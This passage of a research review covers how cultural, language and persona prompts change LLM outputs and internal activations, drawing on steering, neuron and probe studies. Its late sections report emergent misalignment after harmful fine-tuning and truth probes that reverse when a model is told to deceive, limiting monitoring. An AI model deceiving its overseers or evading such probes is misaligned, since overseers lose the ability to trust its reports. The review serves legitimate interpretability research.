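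These results make it hard to say exactly where a model stands, but they are less of a problem for studies of nationality prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad did not name countries in their prompts, and their ratio compares noise with differences between models, not with differences between cues. If a friendly tone moves the Jordanian and Finnish answers by the same amount, the distance between them doesn't change.

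Two findings hold up fairly well. Models tend toward Western values when the prompt names no country, at least in English. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in its self-expressive half, including four by Chinese developers. (The other two refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.) Naming a country can produce a large shift. GPT-4o moved at least 3.74 units toward Jordan, and tone cannot explain this, because the move is larger than any of the tone effects and Tao and colleagues used similar neutral wording with and without the country.

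There is also reasonably good evidence that nationality prompts bring models' answers closer to those of the named countries on average, since this happened on two questionnaires and with several developers' models. Outside value surveys, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that cultural prompts changed models' judgements about mental health, though the effect may depend on the model. The evidence for accuracy in any particular country is much weaker, as the results for Finland and France show. Surveys that compare only averages also cannot show whether models understate the differences among people within a nation, as they did for American identity groups.

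### A test with placebo cues

A more convincing experiment would compare nationality prompts with placebo cues, which change the prompt in a similar way but carry no information about culture. The conversations about chess and grammar are close to placebos. A closer match for "a person from Jordan" might be "a person with customer number 4172", and changing the number would show how much the answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. Researchers could also compare a model's answers to the Jordan prompt with real answers from every other country. If they matched answers from Ghana or Libya as well as those from Jordan, the prompt would have made the model less Western without making it specifically Jordanian.

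Suppose an experimenter asks people in two countries a set of questions, then asks a model the same questions with each country named. For question *i*, let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be the difference between the two human averages and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> the difference between the model's two averages. The size of the model's switch relative to the human difference is

slope = Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub>*m*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub>².

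The slope is 1 for a model that reproduces the differences exactly and 0 for one that doesn't respond to the country. It is above 1 if the model exaggerates the differences and negative if it reverses them. If the human differences on two questions are 0.2 and −0.1, and the model's are 0.5 and −0.2, the slope is 0.12 / 0.05, or 2.4. The experimenter would repeat the calculation with pairs of placebo cues in place of the countries, to see what slopes arise by chance.

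Any bias that affects both countries equally, such as a preference for the last option, cancels out of *m*<sub>*i*</sub>. The experimenter still needs several wordings and tones and both orders of the options, because a bias that is stronger under one country's name remains in *m*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The questions should be new, since researchers have published national results from the World Values Survey for decades. New questions could test concepts as well as opinions by asking people to sort things, for example to say which of 50 remarks are insults. Differences in how people in the two countries rank the remarks would be more informative than differences in how many they call insulting.

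The human answers must also be measured precisely, because errors in *h*<sub>*i*</sub> increase the denominator and make a caricature look milder than it is. Suppose answers within each country have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true difference between the countries is typically 0.1. With 100 people per country, sampling error would lower a true slope of 1 to about 0.85. With 20, the slope would fall to about 0.53, so a model that doubled every national difference would look almost accurate.

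## What happens inside the model when the language or culture changes

When asking in Dutch or naming Jordan changes a model's answers, the model may be arranging objects differently, or it may only be attaching different words to the same arrangement at the end. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, but with openly available models they can investigate by reading and altering the activations.

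A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, which each layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this final step to the list from an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

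### English words in the middle layers

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it processed 1,000 unfinished passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, they could read neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation was more probable than the Chinese word. The Chinese word became more probable only at the end. In their illustration, an unfinished Chinese sentence meaning "This paper is so hard to" leads first to the English word "write" and then to its Chinese equivalent.

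The hypothesis is named after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the different senses. Wu and colleagues propose that models likewise bring all languages into one shared space, which we can partly read in the language that dominated training. In Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed, and English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no dominant language in its middle layers, and the logit lens mostly produced meaningless symbols.

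But BLOOM still had a space shared between languages. Wu and colleagues compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In all four models they tested, including BLOOM, a sentence's activations were more similar to its translation's than to those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 71% in Gemma-2 to 41% in Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages.

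Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics such as animals. Steering vectors calculated from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space centred on English. Wu and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for English, if any. When they made Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative, a vector from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as one from the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.

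Both methods may exaggerate the role of English. The logit lens has to express every activation as a word, so it would show even a concept that belonged to no language as the word most closely tied to it, which is probably English in a model trained mostly on English. English steering vectors might work better just because the model has seen more English, which would make them less noisy estimates of a direction that all languages share. The evidence that languages share a space is therefore stronger than the evidence that the space is English.

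Another experiment by Schut and colleagues suggests that models store a fact separately from the language that expresses it. They took a model's activations for "the capital of Canada is" in two languages and mixed them in various proportions. The model generally still gave the right answer, and only the language of the answer changed.

### Neurons that all languages use

Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) that newer models rely less on English. They studied neurons, small processing units inside a model, across 20 models and six languages. A neuron counted as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on text in that language. Usually, fewer than 1% of neurons met this condition.

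Some neurons met the criterion for all six languages. Within each series of models, such as Qwen, the ratio of these shared neurons to the rest rose from one generation to the next, along with scores on multilingual tests. Removing a shared neuron also became more damaging to text prediction, relative to removing one of the others. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought not tied to any language.

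That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. A neuron needed for every language might process abstract meaning, but it might also process punctuation or numbers. The category that Chen and colleagues call "exclusive" is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes neurons used for five of the six languages.

Circuit tracing gives further evidence of shared processing. A circuit is a small network within a model that accounts for most of its performance on a task. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, among others, as evidence that the same circuit often handles a question in several languages.

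### Asking in Turkish and saying "I live in Turkey"

If a question in Japanese passes through much the same space as one in English, it may also get the same answer. Veselovsky and colleagues give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

The researchers measured this gap with questions that had one American answer and one local answer, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They compared models' accuracy on translated questions and on English questions that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Accuracy was usually more than ten percentage points higher on the English questions that named the country, and 68 points higher for one small model on questions about Bangladesh. The gap was smaller in larger models, and it shrank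 greatly when the researchers put one culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish, before the translated question.

Part of the gap comes from missing information, not a failure to switch. Someone who asks in Russian for a common name "here" may live in Kazakhstan or Germany, but the benchmark counts only the Russian name as correct. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt didn't name a country. Poor Bengali could also have lowered scores on the translated questions, which were compared with questions in English.

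Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find where the country takes effect in Gemma-2-9b, a 42-layer model. They ran the model on one prompt, saved its activations at the last token after a given layer, and inserted them at the same layer while the model processed a second prompt. For example, the first prompt might be the Russian version of the question about names and the second the English version, to which the model would normally answer "George".

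The answer options had letters in the first prompt and numbers in the second. If the model gave a letter after the patch, the patch had copied the first prompt's answer. If it gave the number for "Sergey", the patch had changed the model's choice but kept the second prompt's format. This second outcome became common between layers 23 and 30. Patches from prompts that named a country worked in the same layers and had a stronger effect than patches from prompts that were only translated.

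However, the patch may have carried the idea of the name Sergey rather than a general setting for Russia. Steering vectors are better evidence of a general setting, because averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one answer. Veselovsky and colleagues made these vectors by taking the model's average activations when a country was stated and subtracting the average when none was. A vector calculated only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about cultures, it raised the share only from 75% to 77%, while naming the country raised it to 86%.

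They also tested whether a vector could localise answers for a culture that was not used to make it. For each culture, they averaged the vectors of the other four. The table shows the share of questions that Gemma-2-9b answered with the local option.

| Culture | No country stated | Average vector from the other cultures | Vector from the same culture | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 68% | 78% | 88% |
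| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| United States | 60% | 66% | 74% | 90% |

The averaged vector closed between 14% (France) and 46% (Russia) of the gap between naming no country in the prompt and naming one. It also made answers to the American questions more American, and it had a similar effect when the options came from several different cultures. This suggests that the vector did more than make the model avoid American answers, which could have explained the first result because the other option there was always American. The model may have a general direction that means something like "answer for the place this question comes from", although its effect is weaker than that of naming the place.

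Stating the country in the prompt made the models' short stories more alike. For Gemma-2-9b, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.337 to 0.368, and another model rated the stories as more stereotypical. Steering kept the stories about as varied as they were without a stated country and made them less stereotypical than naming the country did. Some of the flattening that persona prompts cause may therefore come from how they elicit a culture, not from a lack of more varied material in the model.

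### The search for culture neurons

A culture might also depend on particular neurons. The difficulty is that a neuron that responds to Persian culture may only be responding to the Persian language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by subtraction. They recorded how often each neuron was active on texts from six cultures, including proverbs, poems and survey answers. They rescaled the six rates to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy,

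entropy = −Σ *q* log *q*,

where *q* is the rescaled rate for one culture. A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures scores about 1.79, and a neuron that is active for only one scores 0. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% with the lowest scores as culture neurons. They found language neurons in the same way from Wikipedia articles in the six languages, then removed these from the culture neurons.

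On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Setting them to zero made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on text from the others. But the subtraction is incomplete, because at least some of the cultural texts were in the culture's own language, such as a German statement that family is important. A neuron that responds to German slang or verse, which are rare on Wikipedia, could be miscounted as a culture neuron, and so could one that narrowly missed the cut-off for language neurons.

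Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, could not reproduce these results. They applied the method to a model that Namazifard and Galke had also used, but suppressing the neurons it identified barely affected performance on tests of cultural knowledge. They suspect that these neurons respond to token patterns typical of a culture's texts.

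Their own method starts from questions about everyday life in 16 countries. For each neuron, they calculated

score = *n* × ∂*P*/∂*n*,

where *n* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the right answer. This estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They subtracted the scores from prompts that contained only the answer options, and excluded neurons that mattered for simple reading questions whose answer was a country's name. The remaining culture-general neurons made up less than 1% of the total. The table shows how suppressing them changed two models' accuracy.

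| Test | Chance | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life in 16 countries (new topics) | 25% | 66% → 36% | 60% → 32% |
| CulturalBench | 25% | 77% → 57% | 71% → 37% |
| Common sense | 20% | 82% → 75% | 77% → 52% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 50% | 71% → 76% | 64% → 49% |

Qwen's accuracy fell the most on the first test, by 30 percentage points, which left it only 11 points above chance. Suppressing the same number of random neurons lowered its accuracy by less than a point. In Llama, however, suppressing the targeted neurons also made common-sense performance much worse, so those neurons were not purely cultural.

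The researchers also looked for neurons specific to one country. In a typical model, suppressing the Mexican neurons hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, and Spain was the next most affected country on average. The pattern was less clear on a test of etiquette.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that culture-specific and culture-general neurons mainly hold pieces of knowledge and do not act as switches between cultures. A neuron that switched the model to a culture should matter for nearly every question about that culture, but the highest-scoring neuron for Iran helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran, and the highest-scoring culture-general neuron helped with 29% of all questions. A switch could still be spread over many neurons, as Veselovsky and colleagues' steering vectors suggest.

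### Telling 22 countries apart

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much cultural information a model's activations contain. They collected 4,334 statements about customs, food and other topics in 22 countries and removed the countries' names. They then trained a probe to identify the country from Gemma-2-9B's activations.

The probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. For Greece, F1 combines the share of statements the probe labels Greek that are Greek with the share of Greek statements it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all countries. A perfect score was impossible because some statements, such as one that tea is popular, fit several countries, and the list included both England and the United Kingdom. The probe scored above 30% at every layer, including the earliest, so much of the information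 may be in single words, such as the name of a dish.

Khanuja and colleagues also broke the activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature for olives and olive oil was typical of Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, while a feature for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries. The researchers averaged the features for each country to create a profile, then compared the model's writing with these profiles. When a creative-writing prompt mentioned no country, 33.1% of the responses were closest to the profile of the United States and 26.9% to that of the United Kingdom. The method assigned every response to its nearest country, however weak the match, so some of these responses may have had little cultural content.

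When users stated where they were from, the two countries' combined share fell from 60% to about 35%. The researchers also steered the model toward the features of a chosen country without naming it. In 48% of comparisons, two other language models judged the resulting stories more faithful to the culture than stories from prompts that named the country, and in 24% they judged them less faithful. Naming the country worked better for Egypt and Israel. The model therefore contains material for many cultures even when an ordinary prompt doesn't bring it out.

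### Knowing about a culture and sorting as its members do

A shared space does not imply a shared conceptual scheme. Wu and colleagues tested whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence, which is a very coarse comparison. Dutch *fles* and French *bouteille* differ in whether they cover babies' bottles, but a Dutch sentence about a *fles* of wine would still be much closer to its French translation than to a French sentence about taxes. Two schemes that agree on typical cases and differ at the boundaries would pass this test easily. Human schemes often differ in this way, as the Belgian students' did over darts and hiking.

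Knowing facts about each culture does not require a separate conceptual scheme for each one either. An American can learn that pumpkins in Japan are mostly green without learning which squashes Japanese speakers would call pumpkins. This adds a fact about Japan to the American's existing scheme, and GPT-4o may have done the same. Choosing Sergey over George, or linking olive oil to Greece, requires only this kind of knowledge. To sort as Greeks do, a model would have to apply their categories to things that no text describes as Greek.

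Activation patching could test this with borderline objects. Suppose a model that answers correctly in both Dutch and French is given a description of a baby's bottle in each language and has to name it. The Dutch answer is *fles*, the same word as for a wine bottle, and the French answer is *biberon*. Researchers could insert the middle-layer activations from the Dutch prompt while the model processes the French one. If the output is still *biberon*, the middle layers probably hold a description of the object that both languages share, and the model applies each language's categories later. If the output is *bouteille*, the model had probably already put the object in the Dutch category by those layers.

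The closest work changes what a model favours, which is also part of a conceptual scheme. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, gave three small models dilemmas based on the survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees choose, and the model must support or oppose the change. The researchers calculated steering vectors from the difference between the two options in one set of dilemmas. Adding these vectors changed the models' choices in dilemmas outside that set.

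But Dang and colleagues could not steer a model from traditional toward secular values without also moving it from survival toward self-expression values, or the reverse. On average, the unintended shift was 72% to 81% as large as the intended one. Countries' scores on the two scales also correlate, at 0.47, so a country that is one standard deviation more secular is typically about half a standard deviation higher on self-expression. If the scales are comparable, the models may link the two more tightly than countries do. This resembles Suchecki and Florès's finding that models tie valuing equality to redistribution much more closely than people do.

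The vectors contained no information about any country, so they did not select a Danish or Vietnamese scheme. Adding a detailed national profile to the prompt brought the models closer to the four countries tested, though Llama moved only a little. Even an accurate shift would change only the model's values. A steered model might oppose the new holiday policy and still divide holidays into religious and secular ones as it did before.

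## What happens inside the model when it takes on a persona

Dang and colleagues changed a model's values by adding a vector to its activations. A persona prompt might work much the same way, by moving every activation in roughly the same direction. Or it might change how the model relates one concept to another, which would be much closer to switching conceptual schemes.

### Personas as directions

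Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in a model's activations, known as persona vectors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to whole characters. They told three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations over the words of each role's answers. In all three models, the resulting vectors differed most along a direction running from roles that resemble the default Assistant, such as reviewer, to fantastical characters. Steering a model slightly away from the Assistant end made it more likely to adopt a role completely and stop identifying as an AI.

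The researchers also ran one model's answers through its base version and found nearly the same directions, so post-training probably didn't create them. This fits the Persona Selection Model's claim that post-training selects one character from many the model already has.

If a persona only added the same vector *v* to every word's activations, the difference between any two words' activations, *a* and *b*, would stay the same, because (*a* + *v*) − (*b* + *v*) = *a* − *b*. For example, the direction from "bad" to "good" would not change, nor would the direction from "conservative" to "liberal". A vector added at an early layer could have less uniform effects in later layers. Researchers can test whether a persona does more than shift every word equally by comparing these differences across several personas.

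### Building an axis from opposites

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, made this comparison for two political personas. They used a method from Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. To represent a word, they put it into several prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. To build an axis from good to bad, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and calculated

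axis = (1/10) Σ (activations for the positive word − activations for the negative word).

The cosine between a word's vector and the axis gives the word's position between the two poles. The cosine between two axes shows how closely the model relates the two contrasts. For example, if the good–bad and strong–weak axes point in similar directions, moving a word toward "strong" also moves it toward "good".

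Kozlowski and Boutyline had checked the method against ratings of 360 words by 1,750 Americans. The words' positions correlated with the average human ratings on all 32 axes, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. But because these ratings were averaged over a whole population, they could not show whether a model can also arrange words the way a particular group within that population does.

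### The same words as a liberal and as a conservative

Kozlowski and colleagues told eight models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They compared 9,493 common words on 33 axes, which they built separately for each persona. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B, at the 24th of its 32 layers.

Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

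The change looks larger in these correlations than in a direct comparison of the axes. Under the liberal persona, the cosine between the two axes was only 0.39. If words were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between their positions on the two axes would also be about 0.39. The actual correlation is probably higher because words vary mostly along a few directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that three dimensions accounted for over 70% of the variation in words' positions, and that the most important one was close to good versus bad. A moderate tilt of the political axis toward that dimension could therefore produce a high correlation.

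The table shows some of the cosines between axes. A positive cosine means the model associates the two words, and a negative cosine means it associates the first word with the opposite of the second.

| Pair of words | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| "Liberal" and "us" (rather than "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| "Liberal" and "good" | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| "Liberal" and "strong" | 0.37 | −0.46 |
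| "Collective" and "strong" | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| "Hard" and "good" | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| "Hard" and "strong" | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The reversal in the first three rows may reflect little more than which side the model takes. Fans of rival football teams apply "us" and "good" to different teams but can share every concept of football. The last three rows are better evidence of a different conceptual scheme because the prompts didn't mention collectives or hardness. These rows are also consistent with research in political psychology that links the partisan divide to equality, individualism and strictness.

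Most relations between concepts barely changed. "Lawyer" stayed close to "attorney" under both personas, and the kind–cruel axis stayed close to the good–bad one. The average cosine between two axes differed by only 0.099 between the personas, compared with 1.00 for "liberal" and "us". Like the Belgian students' concepts of a sport, the two arrangements therefore broadly agree, with some real differences.

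On this measure, the model without a persona looks like an average of the two political personas, since its correlation of 0.02 is almost exactly midway between theirs. But it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones in its answers, so a model's default can look like a blend in one respect while resembling one group in another.

### Whether real partisans differ in the same way

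The researchers subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one for each of the 528 pairs of axes and compared these differences across the eight models. They correlated at 0.84 on average, so the models changed in very similar ways.

To test whether the changes match real partisan language, the researchers trained word2vec, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. They trained it separately on liberal and conservative collections of news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens in each. The differences between the two sets of vectors correlated with the differences between the personas at 0.64 on average.

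This is some of the best evidence in the debate that a cue can bring out a group's own associations, but the political axis probably has a large influence on the correlation. That axis's cosines with "us", "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise" changed by 0.76 to 1.00. Those five are about 1% of the 528 pairs but account for 8% of all the change, and large differences have even more weight in a correlation. Recomputing the correlation without the political axis would show how well the other axes match.

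A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so it would still be 0.64 if a model doubled every difference between liberals and conservatives. Campaign emails and political podcasts probably exaggerate what ordinary voters think, so a model could match them closely and still caricature most liberals and conservatives. Researchers could check this by asking members of both parties to rate the same words.

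The axes also do not capture which objects belong to a category, which is another part of a conceptual scheme. To test this with the same method, researchers could build an axis from clear examples of sports to clear examples of other activities, then check whether a persona reorders borderline cases such as darts and hiking.

### Effects on ratings

To test whether different arrangements of words affect the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis while asking it to judge words on another. For example, they pushed the activations toward "soft" and asked whether the model associated a word more with "good" or "bad". If the soft–hard and good–bad axes are related, the push should change the answer.

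They calculated how well the cosines between axes predicted these side effects. The liberal persona's side effects had a correlation of 0.59 with its own cosines and 0.44 with the conservative persona's. The conservative persona's side effects had a correlation of 0.74 with its own cosines and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Each persona's cosines predicted the other's side effects fairly well, as we would expect if the two arrangements are mostly alike. But where the cosines differed between personas, the side effects tended to differ in the same direction (a correlation of 0.69), so the changed arrangement seems to affect how the model judges words.

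The researchers also trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability without any persona. For truth they used uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, such as the statement that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, and for morality they used pairs of actions, such as honestly calling in sick and lying about being sick. The probes classified new statements of these kinds with 94% to 99% accuracy without a persona and almost as well with one, except for a truth probe whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

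The same probes gave very different results on controversial statements. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one truth probe gave a median probability of 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, all three kinds of truth probe gave these claims a median well below 50%. Moral judgements changed even more. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of being acceptable was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

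### Playing Charles Darwin

Another set of experiments seems to contradict these results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

The experiments used two kinds of false statement. An era-believed statement is one the character would probably have accepted. For Darwin, an example is that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. An era-false statement is on a similar topic, but the character would have rejected it. If a persona changes what the model represents as true, era-believed statements should move toward "true" more than era-false ones.

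To measure this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They induced the characters in several ways, including a detailed prompt and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. Judging by the models' answers, both methods worked well. The models gave the character's identity at least 98% of the time when asked questions such as who they were.

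However, the probe's scores hardly changed. After fine-tuning, falsehoods believed in the character's era averaged 0.43, 0.05 higher than before. Statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86, so the average for falsehoods had moved about a tenth of the way toward that score.

The models didn't defend the falsehoods much either. The researchers had a fine-tuned model state a false claim that people believed in the persona's era, then told it that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that are still considered true. It often backed down while staying in character.

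Personas did have one selective effect. With a persona prompt, the probe's unscaled scores fell for every kind of statement, even simple facts that have always been true, so the overall drop cannot mean that the model represented everything as less true. But scores fell by only 0.91 for era-believed statements, compared with 1.88 for era-false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this smaller drop as protection of the falsehoods a character would believe.

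Some of this protection has little to do with the particular character. In one version of the experiment, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood in Llama was 0.88 when the prompt contained 32 questions and answers about the character's life. The gap was 0.67 with facts about other characters in the study and 0.36 with general facts from Wikipedia. Much of the effect may therefore come from a prompt about the past, or from any long prompt full of facts. In Qwen 3 8B, though, only facts about the right character produced any protection.

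Another probe, trained to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The model may therefore represent what Darwin would accept separately from what is true. But the era-believed statements included abandoned scientific theories, and the era-false ones included invented historical events, so the probe may have learned to recognise these subjects instead of what the character would believe.

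### When training changes more than the role

Two other kinds of training had larger effects. In character training, the researchers wrote a short description of a character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Their version of Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions after they trained it on harmful medical advice.

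| Training | Change in truth score | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. The first two are for historical characters' beliefs, while the third is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues also report a gap of 0.124 between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30, whereas the figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56.

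The order was the same when both kinds of fine-tuning used the same number of examples. Fine-tuning Llama on a character raised its truth scores by 0.17, while fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, raised them by 0.44. But the misaligned models also defended false statements about ordinary facts, so their behaviour partly reflects a general reluctance to back down.

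The researchers conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. Their comparison of the truth probe's direction at layer 56 before and after training complicates this contrast. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. By this measure, character training changed the model most. It also raised the rate at which Llama denied modern facts the character couldn't have known about by 37.5 percentage points. Repeated training on a character may therefore alter a model's representation of truth in a way that a prompt doesn't.

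### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A prompt can have a large effect too, if it leads the model into the right kind of role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they gave Gemma 3 27B both answers and recorded its activations as it processed "Yes" or "No". They subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative result means the probe rates the wrong answer as more factual.

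The researchers first told the model in a prompt that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the probe's ratings reversed even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe to work on opposite day as well.

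The new probe's ratings still reversed during some longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. By the end, the probe rated wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic as more factual than the right ones, while its ratings for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way, falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general science.

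Two further tests suggest that these changes come from playing a role, not just from reading about an idea. When two models argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings moved back and forth with the side the model was on. After science fiction stories, the ratings changed much less, even when the story was about a language model that became conscious.

### Contested claims and settled facts

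Personas may change how a model represents contested claims but not settled facts, which would reconcile these results. Under both the political personas and the long conversations, the probes' results for ordinary facts stayed mostly the same, while those for controversial statements changed. The choice of model alone probably doesn't explain why the political and historical results differ, because both sets of experiments included Qwen 3 8B.

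The stability of ordinary facts in the political experiments is weak evidence for this explanation, though. Liberals and conservatives agree that *2001* is a science fiction film, so neither persona would be expected to change how the model represents that statement. The historical experiments are a better test, because Darwin would have disagreed with modern physics about the aether. In those experiments, the prompts and persona fine-tuning had little effect on the truth scores.

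The conservative persona offers a similar test. Under this persona, the probes still classified many typically conservative claims as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change. This supports the explanation, because a conservative persona would be expected to accept such claims.

Whether people dispute a claim in the training text may matter more than whether the evidence is conclusive. Many Americans have written that massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election, but few recent writers sincerely defend the aether. Conservatives also write a lot about politics themselves, whereas much of the text about Darwin comes from modern authors who know that the aether doesn't exist. The model might therefore play Darwin as a modern novelist would, while still representing the facts as they are now known.

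Chakras are a harder case because scientists don't disagree about whether they exist. But Gemma answered only 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation, so the facts may not have been firmly settled for this model.

### Activations just before an answer

The results could also differ because the two teams recorded activations at different points in the text. Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. If the model is about to answer as a conservative, its activations there may contain parts of that answer, even if the persona didn't change how it represented the words in the question. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of a statement in the user's message, where the activations are less likely to contain parts of an answer.

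The political researchers checked whether this choice mattered by averaging the activations over all the tokens after the persona instruction. The pattern of differences between the personas was almost the same (a correlation of 0.95), but the differences were only about half as large. The missing half might come from the model preparing its answer. However, the average also includes words such as "when you hear", which come before the word under study and have little to do with it. Including them would shrink the differences even if the persona had changed how the model represents the word itself.

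The steering experiments have the same limitation. Kozlowski and Boutyline had steered only the tokens of the word the model was judging, so any effect on the answer had to pass through the model's representation of that word. In the persona experiments, the researchers steered the last token, which directly produces the answer. Their results show that personas relate concepts differently when the model is about to answer, but not how early the difference begins. Recording activations at the word itself would be a simple test, since the persona instruction comes before the word and could already have changed the model's representation of it.

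Even a small change in the prompt can affect a truth probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on plain statements learn different directions from probes trained on the same statements after a request to judge whether they are correct.

But the position of the last token probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with each statement placed in the model's own reply and found no significant change in the results.

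### Truth or the expected answer

A truth probe may detect only what the model is expected to say, rather than what is true. When a model answers honestly, the correct answer and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained on honest answers could have learned to detect either. The opposite-day experiment shows that a probe can learn to detect the expected answer instead of the correct one.

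*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a game to study this problem, in which a model is sometimes told to deceive. Probes trained only on honest play tracked the truth in the model's middle layers, but their readings were reversed in later layers. A reversed reading therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth, and anyone who monitors a model with such a probe needs to test the probe with the model in many roles.

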